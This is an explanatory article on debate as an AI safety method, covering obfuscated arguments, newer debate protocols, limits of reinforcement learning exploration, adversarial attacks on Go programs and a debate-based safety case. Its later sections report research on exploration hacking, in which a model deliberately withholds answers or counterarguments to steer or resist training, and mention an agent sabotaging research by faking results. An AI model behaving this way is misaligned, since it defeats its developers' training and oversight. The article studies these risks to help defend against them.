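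### Obfuscated arguments

Doubly-efficient debate requires a full argument that people could check step by step. For a large change to a computer program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. Alice would have less work if she broke her claim into a few subclaims and expanded only the one that Bob challenges. This method, called recursive debate, has a serious weakness that Barnes described in 2020 after it appeared in experiments.

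*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses factoring to illustrate the weakness. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and Alice falsely claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob can run a fast test and be confident that she is wrong. But the rules require him to challenge a particular interval, and he would have to factor x to choose the right one. Widely used encryption depends on such factoring being impractical. Alice doesn't know the factors either, but she doesn't need them to make her argument.

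This is an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that it contains a mistake, but neither can find it. Bob has the correct answer to the original question and still loses, because Alice has made refuting her a search problem that he can't solve. If he chose at random among q subclaims in each of d rounds, he might catch the mistake only once in qᵈ debates. With 10 subclaims and six rounds, that is once in a million debates.

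### Prover-estimator debate

The same paper proposes a debate between Alice, the prover, and Bob, an estimator who says how likely each claim is to be true. Bob doesn't have to find the mistake.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how their truth or falsity might go together.
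4. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the larger claim was too high, too low or about right. She earns a reward if his new probabilities shift in the direction she predicted, and loses by the same measure if they shift the other way.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the process repeats with that one. The rewards get larger in each round.
6. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

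Suppose Alice splits her false claim about x into 100 intervals and, for simplicity, that only one of them contains a factor. Bob can defend the right answer, that x is not prime, without factoring x. He says that exactly one interval contains a factor, with a 1% chance for each. Alice then has to choose an interval where Bob's estimate is wrong. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably choose an interval without one. Bob's estimate there is off by only one percentage point, so her reward is small.

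The main theorem shows that if Alice can answer every subquestion and her argument is stable, she can earn a minimum expected reward by telling the truth, whatever Bob does. It also shows that if she often gives wrong answers, some estimator can keep her average reward lower, using moderately more computing power than she does. The extra computing power is moderate only when each claim has few subclaims, because the limit on Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims.

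Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. Suppose a claim about a drug depends on what most studies found, and two thirds of them support it. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all 100 of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 100, because when exactly one subclaim is wrong and it is equally likely to be any of them, each has only a 1% chance of being wrong but the conclusion is certainly wrong.

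Many mathematical proofs belong to the second kind, since one bad step can ruin them. Even if x were prime, Alice couldn't count on winning with a list of 100 empty intervals. She would need a stable argument, and for some true claims she may not be able to find one. The protocol therefore gives up some correct answers to keep out false ones. The researchers suggest handling mathematical subclaims separately, with proofs that a computer can check.

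An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision contains the corrected definition.

The theorem also doesn't give developers a practical way to find a good estimator. To prove that one exists, the researchers describe a process that improves Bob's probabilities step by step until Alice can no longer tell them from the truth. They point out that nobody could run this process, because each step uses correct answers that would take exponential computing power to obtain. Ordinary training would have to find the estimator another way. Alice will answer almost all questions correctly if training reaches the right equilibrium, in which she commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can, and if she can find stable arguments and answer their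 subquestions.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* builds on prover-estimator debate with a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in those answers, using a measure equivalent to the stability number ρ. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim, and so on until it reaches a claim that a person can judge directly.

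Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption and that a majority is enough to justify it. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one of them by checking a single paper at random. If she claims only 50 supporting papers, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can reject that argument as too sensitive to error without reading any of the papers.

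If Alice gives a wrong answer, she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels in her argument. With three levels, 99 subclaims at each split and ρ equal to 4, the full argument has 970,299 claims at the bottom level, but each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the wrong answer. About 300 debates would expose it with 99% probability.

The guarantee holds for each individual question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which the researchers expect to make training more stable. They prove that no protocol can do substantially better on this kind of argument if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can consult but not look inside. When every question at the bottom is different and the argument is this sensitive at every level,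 checking it reliably takes on the order of ρᵈ consultations, even for an honest Bob who can see the whole argument.

Alice now does all the searching. Bob needs to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, but he doesn't need to know which of them are false. The theorem guarantees that an honest Alice wins if she can find a stable way to divide the question and can answer every subquestion along the way. If she can't find such a division, she may lose even with the right answer, and she won't learn from Bob's objection what a better argument would be.

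The table compares the protocols. Its last column assumes that the debaters have already found whatever the second column requires.

| Protocol | Who searches, and for what | Budget assumed | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (Irving and colleagues) | Both debaters, for the answer and the winning replies | Unlimited computing power for both | Perfect play gives the right answer to any yes-or-no problem in PSPACE |
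| Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | Nobody during the debate, because both sides have a procedure that takes T steps | About T log T steps for the honest debater in the basic version | The honest side wins, with a fixed number of human judgements |
| Doubly-efficient debate with a witness (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | Alice, for a solution and an argument that people could check | Similar, counted after Alice has the solution | The judge can verify the solution by checking a few steps |
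| Prover-estimator debate (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*) | Alice, for a stable argument, and training, for a good estimator | Alice can answer her own subquestions, and Bob has moderately more computing power | At the right equilibrium, Alice answers almost all questions correctly |
| Instance-optimal debate (*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*) | Alice, for a stable argument | Alice can answer her own subquestions, and developers can run somewhat more than ρᵈ debates | An honest Alice always wins, and repeated debates expose a wrong answer with high probability |

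## How a win-or-lose reward directs the search for answers

The theorems assume that a debater has already found its answer and argument, but with real models, training has to produce both. Debate trains models by reinforcement learning. A model produces outputs, each output receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. The algorithm can only reinforce outputs that the model has produced.

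### How often a rare answer turns up

Suppose a model has probability p of giving the correct answer on any one attempt, and its attempts are independent. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, 10,000 attempts have only about a 1% chance of including a correct answer. An even chance takes about 693,000 attempts, and a 95% chance takes about three million. Training usually samples far fewer. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, a study of how models learn to solve programming puzzles, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 attempts at each puzzle in a training step. At those odds, a model practising on a single puzzle would be right about once in 62,500 steps.

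However, p can change during training. The same network answers every question, so practice on easy questions can make it better at hard ones. The hard part is raising p from one in a million to one in a hundred. If practice does that, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of including a correct answer, and reinforcement learning can then raise p further.

Many developers train models on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs with automatic tests. The usual name for this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and a correct answer typically earns 1 and anything else 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe what happens under a common algorithm, GRPO, when every attempt fails. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same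 question and gives each one an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + a tiny constant)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer out of 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.9 and each wrong answer's is about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even if some attempts were nearly correct.

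### The dispute over new solutions

Since reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already produces, it might only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures how well the model does on a single attempt. At a large k, pass@k indicates how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

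In one experiment, they trained a model with seven billion parameters on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
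| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became four times as likely to solve a training problem on the first attempt, but the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell slightly. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern across several families of models, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a trained model solved 19, and its untrained version solved the same 19 and four more.

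Coverage can shrink because making some solutions more likely makes others less likely. If training reduces the chance of solving a particular problem from 1% to 0.1% per attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 23%. Yue and colleagues tried making the trained model's outputs as varied as the original model's, which helped a little, but its coverage was still lower.

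A model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, especially with many attempts, so the researchers also read the solutions to the hardest problems. The untrained model had got the right answer to 25 very hard problems from one collection of school mathematics, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions used sound reasoning. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of its success on these problems.

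Whether a solution was "already in the model" depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would include a correct proof given an astronomical number of attempts. If training raised a solution's probability from one in a million to one in two, the original model could technically have produced it, but nobody would have found it there, so a user would regard it as a discovery.

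Sun and colleagues looked for such a case. They adapted Manufactoria, a browser game from 2010 in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They wrote new puzzles and a new programming language, so that a model couldn't have seen the solutions before. In one type of puzzle, the factory had to accept every tape containing a given sequence of colours. A model with four billion parameters solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

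The researchers trained it in three ways.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 if the program passes every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Early progress that stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs fully correct |
| Share of tests passed, then 1 or 0 | Under 1% fully correct for about 450 steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

The formula for rare answers helps explain the third result. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each, or 768 attempts. If the model solved one puzzle in 10,000 attempts after the first stage, about 7% of steps would include a correct program. Over 450 steps, the algorithm would have around 33 chances to reinforce a full solution, compared with almost none at the start.

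This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model from almost never solving a kind of problem to nearly always solving it, but the researchers had to reward partial success. On a separate set of problems about simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar skills. They did much worse when a problem needed a different kind of idea, so their new ability was closer to search than to invention.

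Other researchers have found ways to extend what models can solve. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier experiment called ProRL, which improved models on puzzles they had been poor at. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models can learn to chain simple steps they have mastered individually into lines of reasoning that the original model lacked.

Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 by adding outside help to reinforcement learning. When they trained five models on mathematics with ordinary RLVR, pass@256 fell by an average of 0.5 percentage points. They then identified problems at the edge of each model's ability, gave the model worked examples for 20 of them, and resumed reinforcement learning on problems of mixed difficulty. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points above its starting value. The models learned missing ideas from a teacher's examples, and reinforcement learning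 taught them to use those ideas reliably. Yue and colleagues similarly found that a small model learned to solve more problems by imitating a stronger one.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the conflicting results by treating shrinkage and growth as two stages in how training redistributes probability among outputs. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may produce something new on tasks near the limit of the model's ability. This is consistent with a proof by Foster and colleagues, cited in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), that in many cases reinforcement learning can succeed only if the original model already gives good answers a reasonable probability.

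The survey's conclusion fits the experiments best, though the main ones used models that are small by current standards (4 to 32 billion parameters) and had a reliable computer check to supply the reward. In debate, the reward comes from a judge who may be wrong, and the model still has to produce a good answer before the judge can reward it.

### Ranking two wrong answers

Debate does improve on a pass-or-fail test in one way. When every answer is wrong, the test gives them all zero, but a judge can still pick the better of two. In a group of two, the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets 0. Under the GRPO formula, their advantages are +1 and −1, so the model learns from the comparison even though neither answer is correct.

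A model rewarded for winning debates may not learn anything true, but it can improve in small steps when the judge can tell which of two wrong answers is closer. Suppose the question is how many piano tuners work in a city, and the correct number is 300. If one debater says 5,000 and the other 4,000, a judge with a rough idea of how often people tune pianos will prefer 4,000. The model then starts giving lower estimates, and by the time it reaches 1,000, some of its attempts may be close to 300.

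Suppose the question asks for a factor of 8,633, which is 89 × 97. One debater says 88 and the other says 12. Although 88 is one away from a factor, that doesn't make it more useful than 12. Dividing 8,633 by 88 leaves a remainder of 9, while dividing it by 12 leaves 5, so a judge who favoured small remainders would choose 12. Rewarding "nearly right" factors would send the model in an arbitrary direction.

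Many tasks lie between these two. Wrong programs can be ranked by the share of tests they pass, and in the Manufactoria experiment this measure helped the model make some progress before it stalled. One common reason for stalling is that a wrong program can pass many tests by a method that will never pass them all. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes every test where rejection is the right answer. To improve further, the model would have to abandon that method for one that scores worse at first.

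Judges can also rank wrong answers by qualities unrelated to the truth, such as length, confidence or how easy they are to follow. If judges do this consistently, their comparisons give the model a clear signal in the wrong direction, and training moves it towards those qualities. This would fit the Google DeepMind result in which a model learned to exploit a judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it scored one at a time.

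Michael called the question of how a judge should make this choice "a little bit underexplored." A judge could, for instance, prefer a wrong answer reached by sound reasoning with one arithmetic slip to a closer number reached by guesswork. Correcting the slip would give the right answer, while the guess offers no way to reach it. Debate might make this choice easier, since the opponent has a reason to show where the guesswork begins, but the judge would have to reward the reasoning instead of the final number.

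### A matched opponent

A pass-or-fail test also works badly when it is much too hard or much too easy. A chess beginner who beats a champion once in 1,000 games would lose all of the first 16 more than 98% of the time, and would learn little from the results. Against another beginner, she would win about half her games. If w is the probability of winning, the variance of the reward is w(1 − w), which is largest when w is one half, so a win or loss is most informative when the players are evenly matched.

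In self-play, a system plays against a copy of itself, so each player always has an opponent of its own strength. When one copy finds a better move, the other soon has it too, so winning requires an even better one. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, describes this as a natural curriculum from easy examples to hard ones. It also reports that systems learn faster through self-play than from a database of games, and that one design mastered Go, chess and shogi without human examples.

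Games like Go are the best-known cases of machines discovering things through competition. Yue and colleagues contrast RLVR with these games, where programs have often found new strategies. Irving and colleagues regard a game of Go as a debate about the best opening move. A beginner can't judge the move directly, but can watch two strong players continue from it and see who wins. Irving and colleagues take AlphaZero's success as a reason for confidence that debate could reach superhuman performance.

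Competition alone doesn't produce the search in Go, though. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes how KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, learns in the same general way as AlphaZero.

1. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search program uses these suggestions to explore many possible continuations of the game.
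3. The program plays the move that the search favours.
4. The network learns to suggest the moves that the search chose, and to predict who won the game.

The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, which gives the network something better to imitate. The search can do this because the rules of Go specify exactly what each move does to the board. To explore its options the same way, a debater would have to predict how the judge and its opponent would respond.

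Language also offers far more options than Go, where even random play will eventually try every legal move from a common position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 words, and almost all of them are nonsense. Yue and colleagues point out that language models can learn from rewards only because earlier training leads them to sensible sentences. That training also restricts them, because an attempt that departs from familiar patterns will usually fail and earn a low reward, which makes the model less likely to try anything like it again.

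In work led by Samuel Arnesen that Michael described in his talk, a Llama model learned to debate by competing against itself, and its judge became more accurate as the debaters became stronger. The model was practising how to argue, so this supports the idea that competition improves the search for arguments, but it is weaker evidence that competition helps find new answers.

### Effort, risk and cycles

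A debater only has to be better than its opponent. If Bob estimates that there are 5,000 piano tuners, Alice can win with 4,000 as well as with 300, even if 300 is much closer to the truth. In self-play this would normally be temporary, because Bob learns to say 4,000 and Alice has to improve again. But the improvement stops when neither copy comes up with a better answer.

Win-or-lose rewards also affect how much risk a debater should take. Suppose Alice has a careful answer that would win 30% of the time, and an unusual one that would be brilliant 40% of the time and absurd the other 60%. If a brilliant answer always wins and an absurd one always loses, Alice should choose the unusual one, even if its average quality is lower, because a bad loss gets the same reward as a narrow one. If her careful answer would win 70% of the time, she should choose that instead.

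A win-or-lose reward can help with discovery because it gives the weaker side a reason to try ideas that a cautious system would never risk. It also gives a debater that expects to lose with an honest argument a reason to bluff with an obfuscated one.

Another problem is that training can go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who learns to beat rock will play paper, the opponent will learn to play scissors, and then rock wins again. Both players keep changing strategy, but neither improves overall. Irving and colleagues describe how this could happen in debate. If both debaters become honest, they may forget how to defend themselves against lies. A debater that happens to lie would then win, and dishonesty would spread until the debaters learned to counter it again. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would be stable and listed this as a claim still to test.

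Whether cycles occur depends on the game. *GARIP* (2026) tested a method that stabilises self-play by tying a player to a running average of its past strategies. The researchers measured each trained player's weaknesses by freezing it and training a new opponent to beat it. The method helped in games where ordinary self-play cycled. In a board game where ordinary self-play did not cycle, it produced the player that was hardest to exploit, and the new opponent won only 25% of games against it.

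A developer can't easily detect any of this from win rates during training, because two copies of one network each win about half their games against each other whether they are improving, staying the same or cycling through the same strategies.

### What self-play missed in Go

Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that beat the Go program KataGo in more than 97% of games. By 2022 KataGo was far stronger than any human, and in these games it was searching enough to play at a superhuman level. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo lost even though Go seems well suited to self-play, since the rules determine the winner and the number of moves is limited.

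The opponent played Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. But it had found a kind of position, involving a group of stones arranged in a loop, in which KataGo didn't detect the threat to its stones until it was too late. Human experts learned the technique and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but it still lost 72% of games when it searched ten million positions per move.

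The researchers found this weakness, which self-play had missed, by using a similar learning method with a different opponent and starting point. Their program played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only how to beat it. They started it with a random network, partly to encourage it to explore moves that a strong player would ignore. Since a beginner would have lost every game, they first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

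KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to the program's training, and it learned to defeat the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against this version and tested two further defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, to test whether the network's design caused the weakness. The table includes results from both studies.

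| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, after repair | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, after further repair | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each repair made the program harder to beat, and defending against any one known attack took fairly few resources. But each time, a newly trained attacker found another way to win, usually a variation on the same kind of loop. A human who understood the original trick could have countered the variations easily, but the programs had learned to recognise only particular examples, not the general idea.

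Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. They suggest that a program that plays only against an equally strong opponent with the same way of reasoning may explore less and get stuck with a flawed method of judging whether stones are safe. They didn't test this directly. Among other remedies, they propose training against a varied population of opponents.

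The gap also appears where no one set out to find it. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, a pattern that human players learn as beginners, even though it won all 20 of its games against top professionals.

So two well-matched debaters could both overlook an answer that would beat them. Developers would need separate evidence, sometimes called an exploration guarantee, that training hadn't missed such answers. This evidence may be harder to get than it was for Tseng and colleagues, because in Go the rules show immediately that an unexpected move has won.

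### Paying people to search

Economists have studied similar incentives for people. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask why courts and other organisations rely on opposing sides when they could hire one neutral investigator. In their model, a decision-maker can choose option A, option B or neither. Evidence for only one option favours that option, and evidence for both cancels out. She can't observe how hard anyone looked for evidence, so she has to base their pay on her decision.

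Suppose each search costs the investigator $1 and has a 40% chance of finding evidence. Suppose also that he is neutral and earns money only when the decision is A or B. If he has already found evidence for A, finding evidence for B would cancel it and lose him his payment. To make searching for both worthwhile, the decision-maker would have to offer him $12.50 for a decision either way, which comes to an average payment of $6. If each search had a 50% chance of success or more, no payment of this kind would make it worthwhile to search for both.

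With two advocates, one searches for evidence on A and is paid only if the decision is A, and the other does the same for B. Each advocate wins when he finds evidence and the other doesn't, which happens 24% of the time, so a payment of about $4.17 for winning covers the cost of his search. The decision-maker pays the two advocates a total of $2 on average, exactly what their searches cost, and gets the same evidence for a third of the price.

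This supports using debate to find evidence, because neither side has to search for anything that would hurt its own case. It doesn't support using debate to find new options, because the model fixes the two options, A and B, in advance. An advocate for A who discovered a better option C would earn nothing by mentioning it.

Innovation contests are closer to the problem of finding new answers, because competitors submit their own solutions. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) analysed 9,661 software contests to see what happens when more people compete. With more rivals, each competitor had less chance of winning and put in less effort, but it was more likely that someone would find an exceptional solution. Adding competitors improved the best result when it was very uncertain how to solve the problem, while the loss of effort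 mattered more when the way to solve it was fairly clear.

A group of people has two advantages over one person in searching for a solution. The first is that the group makes more attempts. If ten people each have an independent 5% chance of finding a solution, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them will. The second is that people differ in what they know, so a problem that defeats nine of them may be easy for the tenth. A debate between two copies of one network gets little of this second advantage because both copies have the same knowledge. Even ten copies of a model that finds the answer once in a million attempts have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it if each tries once.

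## Whether training finds the answer that would win

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, considers the risk that debaters miss a winning answer a major unsolved problem in its plan for using debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) presents the plan as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

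In this setting, an AI company uses an agent to do AI research, and the agent could sabotage the work, for example by faking results. The agent takes on questions that would need 5 to 15 days of human labour. It might run for 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and send back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre.

### The four claims in the safety case

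Before relying on such an agent, the company would have to defend four claims.

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, meaning that neither debater could do much better by changing its behaviour in any way.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small while the agent is in use, because training continues.
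4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few mistakes.

Suppose that effective sabotage takes at least 50 bad actions. An agent that takes 10,000 actions and errs in 0.1% of them will make about 10 mistakes, so the company has a wide margin. But the 0.1% figure would come from a theorem about the equilibrium. If training stopped somewhere else, the company would have no reason to believe the figure, even though the theorem would still be true.

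In the holiday question, for example, both debaters open with Hawaii at the global equilibrium. But if neither ever suggests Hawaii, both can settle on Bali, and no variation tried in training does better. This is a local equilibrium, and rewards level off there just as they would at the global one.

Buhl and colleagues therefore divide the first claim into three parts. Models that play the equilibrium must exist and be small enough to run, training must have converged, and it must have converged to the global equilibrium. A proof could establish the first part, and rewards that level off are evidence for the second. They offer little support for the third. They note that a related kind of game is easy to solve when all the strategies fit in a table, but the strategies in a debate don't. They also warn that a model may learn something from many examples that would take an enormous tree of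 arguments to justify.

### Avoiding an answer on purpose

A model that never suggests Hawaii may be unable to think of it, or may be avoiding it because training would make the answer more common once the model gave it. Researchers call this deliberate avoidance "exploration hacking". Buhl and colleagues consider it the most likely reason for training to miss the equilibrium, though they call this "mostly a hunch".

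*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) formally defines exploration hacking by two conditions. The first is that, on some of the training questions, the model almost never produces the outputs that the developers want to reinforce. The second is that the model can produce those outputs, and would if the question were worded a little differently or its weights were slightly changed. A model that has never learned the answer meets only the first condition.

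In a debate, the answer that Bob avoids might be a counterargument. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* describes a debater that could show why an argument is flawed but doesn't, so the wrong side wins. This is worse than missing a holiday destination, because training then rewards Alice for the flawed argument.

The zero-sum reward discourages Bob from withholding the counterargument, because he loses the round when he does. If he uses it occasionally, he wins those rounds, and training makes him use it more often. But if he uses it only once in a million debates, training will hardly ever have an example to reinforce.

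Jang and colleagues trained models to hold back and found that these models could resist reinforcement learning. However, monitoring could detect them, and further training on good examples quickly recovered the hidden abilities. Current frontier models sometimes reasoned about holding back when they had enough information about their training. This is weaker evidence, because a model can reason about a strategy without being able to carry it out.

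Developers can't rule out exploration hacking by checking that rewards have risen. Jang and colleagues point out that a model could explore enough to improve while steering training towards a result well below its best.

### What an exploration guarantee would have to show

To defend the first claim, Buhl and colleagues want an exploration guarantee. One advantage is that developers wouldn't need to define scheming or read a model's intentions. They would only need to show that the debaters weren't giving up large rewards from strategies they hadn't tried. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee and call this a "major gap", but they suggest several places to start:

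- Developers could draw many answers from a model they trust and keep the best. If these beat the trained debater's answers, the debater has missed something.
- A separate model could learn to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Developers could freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that she wasn't holding back.
- Researchers could study the network's weights for signs that a little more training data of some kind would greatly change the reward.

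The first test works only for answers the trusted model gives fairly often, since a small sample will almost never include a rare one.

The third test resembles the attacks on KataGo, which were much better at exposing weaknesses than at showing that none remained. If Bob starts as a copy of Alice, he may also share her blind spots.

Another approach is to look for "bad contexts", inputs that resemble the training questions but would make the model behave differently. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, suggested treating exploration hacking as a problem of this kind. If a slight rewording made Bob produce the counterargument, developers would know that he had been avoiding it. The method couldn't reveal an answer that Bob can't produce under any wording.

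No mathematical proof yet shows that training will find the winning answer, either. Standard learning theory proves that training gets close to the best result when the problem is convex, which means roughly that if no small change improves a model, no other model is better. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem. UK AISI's research agenda points to newer theories designed for neural networks, but Pfau said that researchers were "pretty far from such results".

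Showing that a debater uses everything it knows might be enough for safety, but for discovery, developers would want to know that there isn't a much better answer. Checking that could, in general, be as hard as searching for one. The safety case doesn't separate these goals, because it defines honesty as giving correct answers. UK AISI lists finding a better definition of honesty as an open problem and thinks it could reduce the resources debate requires. Under a better definition, a debater that had never thought of Hawaii could count as honest when it recommended Bali.

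The value of an exploration guarantee also depends on the judge. Buhl and colleagues note that more exploration doesn't necessarily improve the results if the reward is faulty. If the judge can be misled, a debater that searches more thoroughly for ways to win will also find more ways to mislead the judge.

### Learning from a judge whose rules are unknown

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, by Lechner, Pathak, Sabato and Urner, studies a simplified version of the training problem in which the debaters have to learn from the judge's verdicts how the judge will rule. Earlier theorems assume that the debaters already know this.

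The researchers put learning first because they think an AI's advantage over people is more likely to come from having learned facts about the world that people haven't, as AlphaFold did when it learned to predict protein shapes. They doubt that even a superhuman AI could efficiently solve the hardest problems in PSPACE, because probably no physical machine could.

Each of the T rounds has five steps.

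1. A question arrives.
2. Alice answers yes or no.
3. Alice and Bob take turns choosing arguments from a fixed list.
4. The judge rules yes or no, and both debaters see the verdict.
5. The correct answer stays hidden, even after the round.

Alice wins if the verdict matches her answer. Otherwise, Bob wins. Both know a set of possible judges and know that it includes the real one. With any judge in the set, Alice can force a verdict for the correct answer to each question by arguing well, but she can't force one for the wrong answer. The measure of success is the number of wrong answers Alice gives, which neither debater ever learns.

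### An opponent who has no reason to try

Suppose each debater tries to minimise the number of rounds it would lose in the worst case. This is a sensible goal for Alice but not for Bob. In Bob's worst case, Alice always has the right answer and an argument he can't defeat, so he loses all T rounds whatever he does. Every strategy, including giving up, is therefore equally good for him by this standard.

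Lechner and colleagues show the consequences with a game that has one yes-or-no question and two possible arguments, A and B, one of which is decisive. If Alice uses the decisive argument, the judge gives the correct verdict whatever Bob says. If she uses the other, the judge follows Bob, who can point to either answer. Neither debater knows which answer is correct or which argument is decisive, so there are four possible judges, one for each combination.

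Alice picks one of the four combinations of answer and argument at random. She keeps it until she loses, then discards it and picks another at random. The table shows what happens if the correct answer is yes and the decisive argument is A.

| Alice's answer | Alice's argument | If Bob gives up and supports her answer | If Bob opposes her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | A | Alice wins | Alice wins |
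| Yes | B | Alice wins | Alice loses |
| No | A | Alice loses | Alice loses |
| No | B | Alice wins | Alice loses |

The bottom row is the dangerous one because if Bob gives up, Alice wins with the wrong answer and never changes it. She has a one in four chance of starting in that row, so over T rounds she gives at least T/4 wrong answers on average, or 250 in 1,000 rounds. She can also reach that row after losing with "no" and argument A, which raises the average to about a third of all rounds.

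If Bob always opposes her, Alice loses with every combination except the correct one. She tries between zero and three losing combinations before finding it, so she loses 1.5 times on average, however many rounds they play. The theorem therefore limits her wrong answers to 1.5 on average. The actual average in this game is 1, because one of the three losing combinations has the right answer with the wrong argument.

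### Measuring regret

Lechner and colleagues solve the problem by giving Bob a different goal. They call a round irrefutable if Alice has the correct answer and arguments that defeat every possible reply. Bob shouldn't be blamed for losing such a round, so they subtract it:

Bob's regret = rounds Bob loses − irrefutable rounds

Alice's regret is the number of rounds she loses, since she would never have to lose if she knew the judge. The two numbers together limit the number of wrong answers:

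wrong answers ≤ Alice's regret + Bob's regret

Suppose that in 100 rounds Alice loses 10 and Bob loses 90, and that 85 of Bob's losses were irrefutable. Alice's regret is 10 and Bob's is 5, so the limit is 15. The limit holds because Alice had the right answer in all 85 irrefutable rounds, and only 15 rounds remain.

The result is useful for theorists, who need to state the right goal before they can prove that debaters reach it. It is less of a warning about training in practice. Developers reward Bob for winning against the Alice he actually faces, and in this game opposing her always does at least as well as giving up and sometimes does better. Training would therefore favour opposition as long as Bob tried it occasionally. Developers also couldn't use regret as a reward, because to identify the irrefutable rounds they would have to know how the judge would respond to replies Bob never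 made.

### When opposed debaters err in half the rounds

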